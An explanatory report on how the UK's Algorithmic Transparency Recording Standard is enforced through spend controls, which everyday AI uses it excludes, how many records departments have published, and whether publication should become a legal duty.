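In February 2025 the government added the ATRS to its spend controls, so central government can raise the standard with a department before the department pays for a tool. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) requires teams to publish a record for any tool in scope or show how they plan to. Teams must explain how they are doing this if their spending request has a "control" rating for assurance, or if it counts as high under the Risk and Importance Framework.

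A team can answer "no". The UK government states that this will not lead to automatic rejection, but the team must explain why its spending cannot meet the commitment. Reviewers can then decide whether the explanation is good enough. The rule accommodates projects with a genuine security problem, but a team that has not planned for a record could also get its money. A team that answers "yes" may have only a plan to show, and the guidance includes no later check that the team published the record.

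The question will not come up for many tools. The framework rates projects by cost, risk and political priority, and the trade news site PublicTechnology reported that a digital service now counts as high-risk on cost if it takes more than £50 million to develop and run over its lifetime. Consult, a small in-house tool that uses a rented model, almost certainly costs far less. Unless it was rated high for another reason or had a "control" rating, its team would not have to explain anything about the ATRS to get funding. The duty to publish applies regardless of cost, so for cheaper tools the department's own point of contact has to make sure the record is published.

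### Why everyday AI use stays off the register

A department does not have to write, clear or update a record when an official uses Microsoft Copilot to summarise an internal meeting. The department is in scope of the ATRS, but the UK government gives this use as an example of what the ATRS leaves out, because it involves no significant decision and no direct contact with the public. The ten principles of the Playbook still apply, so the official should check the summary for mistakes.

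The exclusion is sensible for most meetings, because a public record of every set of meeting notes would make it harder to find the tools that affect people's benefits or visas. But a summary that leaves out a colleague's objection could influence a policy, and nobody outside the department would know that AI had written it.

Some uses resemble both Consult and the meeting notes. Suppose an official pastes 40 complaints from the public into Copilot and asks for the main themes. This is much the same task as Consult's, and the policy counts processing complaints as an impact on the public. But it is also ad hoc use of an LLM by one civil servant, which the policy excludes in its meeting example. Even if the use is in scope, the department's point of contact is unlikely to hear of it, because their job is to map tools and Copilot would look like ordinary office software. A department could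 fix this by telling staff to report any regular use of a general chatbot on material from the public.

Much of the everyday use of generative AI in government, including most drafting, research and note-taking, therefore never reaches the register. A freedom of information request may not reveal it either. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported on one such request, which showed that the Ministry of Defence does not centrally track where staff use AI in policy documents and leaves individuals to verify the output.

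## Checking whether departments comply and what the rules achieve

Outsiders can check whether departments follow the ATRS more easily than whether they follow the generative AI guidance, because departments publish their ATRS records on GOV.UK. Anyone can count the records, read them and compare them with other accounts of the same tools.

### How many records exist

The number of records has grown quickly since the government made the standard mandatory. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service reported 59 records, 53 of which it had added in the previous 12 months. Das and Guha (2026) included 133 UK records in the dataset they assembled in mid-2026 for *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. Figures for the period between come from the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a ministerial answer by Clark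 (2025) in *Public Sector*, and the OECD article *Designing transparency for government AI*.

| Date | Records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mandatory rollout | 6 | Government Digital Service |
| January 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee |
| May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
| July 2025 | More than 70 | Clark |
| About spring 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |
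| Mid-2026 | 133 | Das and Guha |

In November 2025 another minister told Parliament that there were over 36 records (Murray, 2025, *Public Sector*), about half the number Clark had given in July. Murray was probably repeating an old figure, so counting the records on GOV.UK is safer than relying on a minister's answer.

The total also includes records from bodies that do not have to publish them. In the months before May 2025, the Government Digital Service published 26 records from departments and arm's-length bodies and 10 from devolved administrations and local government. Camden Council, for example, published a record of a tool that finds tenants who are falling behind on their rent.

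The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending, found only 33 records almost a year after the mandate and concluded that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. DSIT's witnesses agreed that departments should publish more. The committee was also "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage over the rest of the public sector. In its second recommendation, it asked DSIT to report within six months on departments' compliance with the ATRS.

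The government accepted this in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), but set January 2026 as the date for the report. It later announced that departments had met their target for publishing records by the end of 2025, and said the records gave "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. That claim is overstated, because the target covered only departments' own tools that they had identified by March 2025.

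DSIT's later letters to the committee contain little about compliance, with the possible exception of one dated 18 November 2025 on the committee's recommendations. That letter, which appears in the official list of the inquiry's publications, UK Parliament's *Use of AI in Government* (2024), is the first place to look for DSIT's own account of compliance. DSIT wrote again in May 2026 to postpone its work on several recommendations, but the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) does not mention the ATRS. DSIT's permanent secretary wrote on 14 July 2026 about recommendation 3, which concerns digital skills, and did not mention the ATRS (Mian, 2026).

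### Why the count needs a total

The public can't tell how fully a department has complied from the number of records it has published, because that also depends on how many of its tools are in scope. Ten records would cover nearly all the tools of a department with 11 in scope, but only a fifth of them if it had 50.

The government has not published a total that readers could use to tell these cases apart. In January 2026 an MP asked how many AI tools central government was using. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, replied on 24 February that no single mandated reporting mechanism "centrally tallies every operational tool". On 13 February, Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, had answered a question about whether the government kept a register of AI systems by pointing to the ATRS repository, which does not show what is missing from it.

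The right total for measuring compliance is the number of tools in scope of the ATRS, not the number of all AI tools. Many AI tools are out of scope because they have no significant effect on the public, while some simpler software is in scope. Pi, Li and Singh found in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that about a tenth of the registered tools were rule-based classification systems. GDS must know at least part of the total, because it asked each organisation to map its tools and could not have judged whether departments had met the 2025 target without a list of the tools they had identified. If GDS published the number of in-scope tools each department had identified, outsiders could see how many of them still had no record, but not how many tools the mapping had missed.

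Comparisons with other countries do not fill the gap, because registers differ in which bodies they cover and in what they count as one system. Das and Guha's dataset has 3,611 records from the United States, 1,507 from the Netherlands and 133 from the UK, but they warn against treating the registers as censuses.

The best early evidence on compliance comes from a National Audit Office survey published in March 2024. Of the 87 government bodies that responded, 32 (37%) had deployed AI. Only eight of the 32 described themselves as "always or usually compliant" with the ATRS, according to Computer Weekly, and the repository held seven records at the time. Some of the eight may have had no tools in scope, so nothing to publish, but others may have overstated their compliance. The survey took place before the standard became mandatory, so it provides a starting point but little evidence about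 compliance now.

The departments with the most records are not necessarily those whose decisions affect people most. According to Pi and colleagues, the top five are the departments for education, science, health and business, and the Ministry of Justice. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and the Home Office, which issues visas, are not among them. These two may have fewer tools in scope or more grounds for exemption, but without a count of tools and exemptions, outsiders cannot rule out that they have published a smaller share of the records they should.

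### Whether the records are complete and up to date

Pi and colleagues compared the ATRS with China's algorithm register by reading the official rules and guidance for both and analysing the published entries. They looked at each register's aims, legal basis, scope, required information and maintenance, but did not try to measure how well either works.

In China, companies that offer AI services to the public must register before launch, and regulators can block unregistered services. Companies submit detailed assessments of their own systems and must report changes within ten working days, but the public sees only a short summary. In the UK, by contrast, the public can read the whole record, apart from any exempt parts, but nobody outside the organisation verifies it. The organisation decides when a change is big enough to require an update, has no fixed deadline for making one, and faces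 no penalty if it doesn't.

The Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment Tool (DARAT) was meant to help police officers in Hampshire and Thames Valley grade the risk of further domestic abuse. Its transparency record, published in 2022 while the tool was in development, gives the tool's purpose and data sources and lists 46 risk factors. The record contains no impact assessment, but the police promised to provide one before they deployed the tool. When Pi and colleagues checked in 2025, the assessment had still not appeared and the record had not changed. They learned from a report by Amnesty International UK that the police had put DARAT on hold.

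This is weaker evidence against the mandate than it may seem, because police forces publish voluntarily and the record dates from the pilot of the standard. The police had promised to do the assessment before deploying the tool, so they did not break that promise if they never deployed it. Their clearer failure was leaving the record unchanged after they stopped work. A reader could reasonably have believed that officers were already using the tool or soon would be.

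Central government has the same problem: DSIT's record for Consult is out of date. Two examples are too few to show how common this is, but a small audit could estimate it. An auditor could pick 20 records at random, compare each tool's listed phase with press releases and parliamentary answers, and look for the title and date of each impact assessment. If a fifth of all records were out of date, the sample would contain about four of them on average. The auditor would miss any change that a department never mentioned publicly, so the true figure could be higher.

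Das and Guha give a much more favourable picture. They reduced each country's register to a common set of 23 possible fields, then checked which fields it had and how often organisations filled them in. On this measure, UK records were more than 99% complete. But Das and Guha coded the UK register as having no fields for risks, appeals or legal basis.

This coding is wrong, at least for risks and appeals. Tier 2 of the ATRS template has fields for both, and DSIT filled them in for Consult. Pi and colleagues also found impact assessments and measures against risks in the UK entries. Das and Guha may have used the searchable list of records on GOV.UK rather than the full text of each record. The list has basic details such as the organisation and phase. If so, their 99% shows only that departments fill in the simple fields, not how well they answer the harder questions about risk.

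In *Government Departments*, the minister Clark (2025) mistakenly told Parliament that the ATRS came "with contestability mechanisms for appeals and redress". The ATRS has a field about appeals, but a team can complete it by writing that there is no appeals process, as DSIT did for Consult.

### What a second inventory can reveal

One way to look for missing records is to compare the ATRS with another inventory. Das and Guha used Public Sector Tech Watch, a European inventory with 135 UK entries. They looked for possible matches using names, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions, then checked each one by hand. They confirmed only six matches with the 133 ATRS records.

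Das and Guha warn that the 129 tools with no matching entry in the register do not prove that departments left them off. The two lists may give the same tool different names, or one may describe a whole programme where the other describes a single system. The lists may also have been updated at different times. Many of the tools could be outside the mandate anyway, for example because a council runs them or because they never reached a pilot.

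The overlap can't give a reliable total either. Statisticians sometimes estimate the size of a population they can't count directly by multiplying the lengths of two lists and dividing by the number of matches. Here that would give 133 × 135 ÷ 6, or about 3,000 tools. But the method assumes that both lists draw on the same population and that the researchers found every match, and neither assumption is safe.

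The 129 entries are more useful as leads. A journalist or auditor could exclude those from councils and other bodies outside the mandate, then ask each remaining department whether it still uses the tool and whether the tool is in scope. If both are true, the department should either have a record or be able to name an exemption. This method will not work in the rare cases where a department may refuse to confirm that a tool exists.

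### Whether the rules change what officials do

A department could publish every record on time without changing how it runs its tools. In 2025, the Government Digital Service (GDS) planned to assess whether the records were achieving their original aims, and the UK government reports that GDS evaluated their effect on public trust in March 2026. The government's summary describes the method as an analysis of published records but gives no results. Such an analysis could show whether the records are clear, but not whether reading them increases trust in the government. To find that out, GDS would need to ask people, ideally comparing those who had read a record with those who had not.

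There is some evidence that the records help investigators. Pi and colleagues cite Amnesty International UK's 2025 report on police algorithms, *Automated Racism*, as an example of a campaign group using the register to examine government tools. They also argue that preparing and maintaining records can change how an organisation works, but they could not test this because they worked from public documents and did not observe officials.

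There is even less evidence about the generative AI guidance. No published audit, survey or evaluation appears to measure whether officials follow it. The government often does not know where staff use these tools or how well they use them. In January 2026 a peer asked what proportion of answers to written parliamentary questions officials had researched or drafted with AI. In *Written Questions*, Smith of Basildon (2026) replied for the government in February that it did not collect this information.

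Existing figures mostly cover preparation, such as how many departments have an AI strategy or how many staff have taken a course. The measures Mian described to the committee in July 2026 are similar, and include the size of the digital profession, recruitment and retention, and the number of people who complete training. These are reasonable measures of skills, which the committee had asked about in that recommendation, but they do not show whether staff follow the guidance.

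Departments could directly measure whether staff follow the rules. If an approved tool logs prompts, auditors could read a random sample and count how many contain information that staff should not have entered. To test human review, a manager could insert known errors into some drafts, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before the drafts go out. Neither test would detect staff who use a free chatbot on their own phones. An anonymous survey might, though some people would not admit to it.

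### Whether publication should be a legal duty

Ministers and researchers disagree about whether anyone enforces the ATRS. Murray told Parliament in February 2026 that the government enforces it through spend controls, which require a team to commit to publishing a record before it receives funds. Pi and colleagues found no formal enforcement mechanism and noted that a department can deploy a tool without registering it. Murray overstates the enforcement, because the government's own rules let a team explain why it cannot commit. Spend controls put some pressure on large new projects but do little about tools a department has already paid for.

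The government has recognised part of this weakness. In June 2025 HM Treasury reported that officials were working on a way to check what teams had delivered with their funding when new digital services are assessed. If assessors refused to pass a service until its transparency record was public, teams would have more reason to keep a promise made at the funding stage.

Critics want stronger measures. Pi and colleagues report that in 2022 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, during its inquiry into new technology in the justice system, called for regular reviews of the register and some form of penalty for missing or incomplete entries. In March 2024 a group of charities, academics, lawyers, think tanks and unions asked the government to make the ATRS a legal requirement. In their letter, Public Law Project's *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the need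 for a statutory duty* (2024), they welcomed the new mandate and proposed an amendment to the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. That bill lapsed before the 2024 general election.

Supporters of a legal duty to publish worry about algorithms treating people unfairly. The charity Glitch argues in *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights* that AI and automated decisions disproportionately affect Black people and other marginalised communities who already face discrimination. People can't easily challenge a tool they don't know exists. With a legal duty, they could ask a court to make a department publish. The duty would also survive a reorganisation like the one in July 2026, whereas a policy depends on whichever department inherits it.

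The government argued against making the ATRS a legal duty after its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. The Cabinet Office called the ATRS "a maturing standard" and said that putting it into law too early could make it harder to keep up with the technology. It promised to reconsider once the standard had matured, and admitted that it had no comprehensive view of the automated decision-making tools that public authorities were using.

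This argument was reasonable when departments had published only a handful of records. It is weaker now that they have published more than a hundred and the government has settled the scope and exemptions. The template is still changing, but Parliament could put the duty to publish into an Act and let ministers update the template. The government would need a different reason to object to that, such as the cost of compliance or the risk that departments would have lawyers reduce every record to the legal minimum.

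Penalties are harder to justify. A regulator can punish a department for a missing record only if the regulator knows the tool exists, so it would first need the list of in-scope tools that the public lacks. A fine would also only move money between parts of government. Chinese regulators have much stronger powers, but Pi and colleagues are unsure how far officials there can verify what companies submit.

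Departments could publish the missing totals without a new law. The Public Accounts Committee suggested that each organisation report on its progress with AI in its annual report, and the government agreed. According to Beyond the Vote, DSIT moved the deadline for this work from June to December 2026. If the new guidance on annual reports also required the number of tools in scope and the number with a published record, MPs could compare departments every year.
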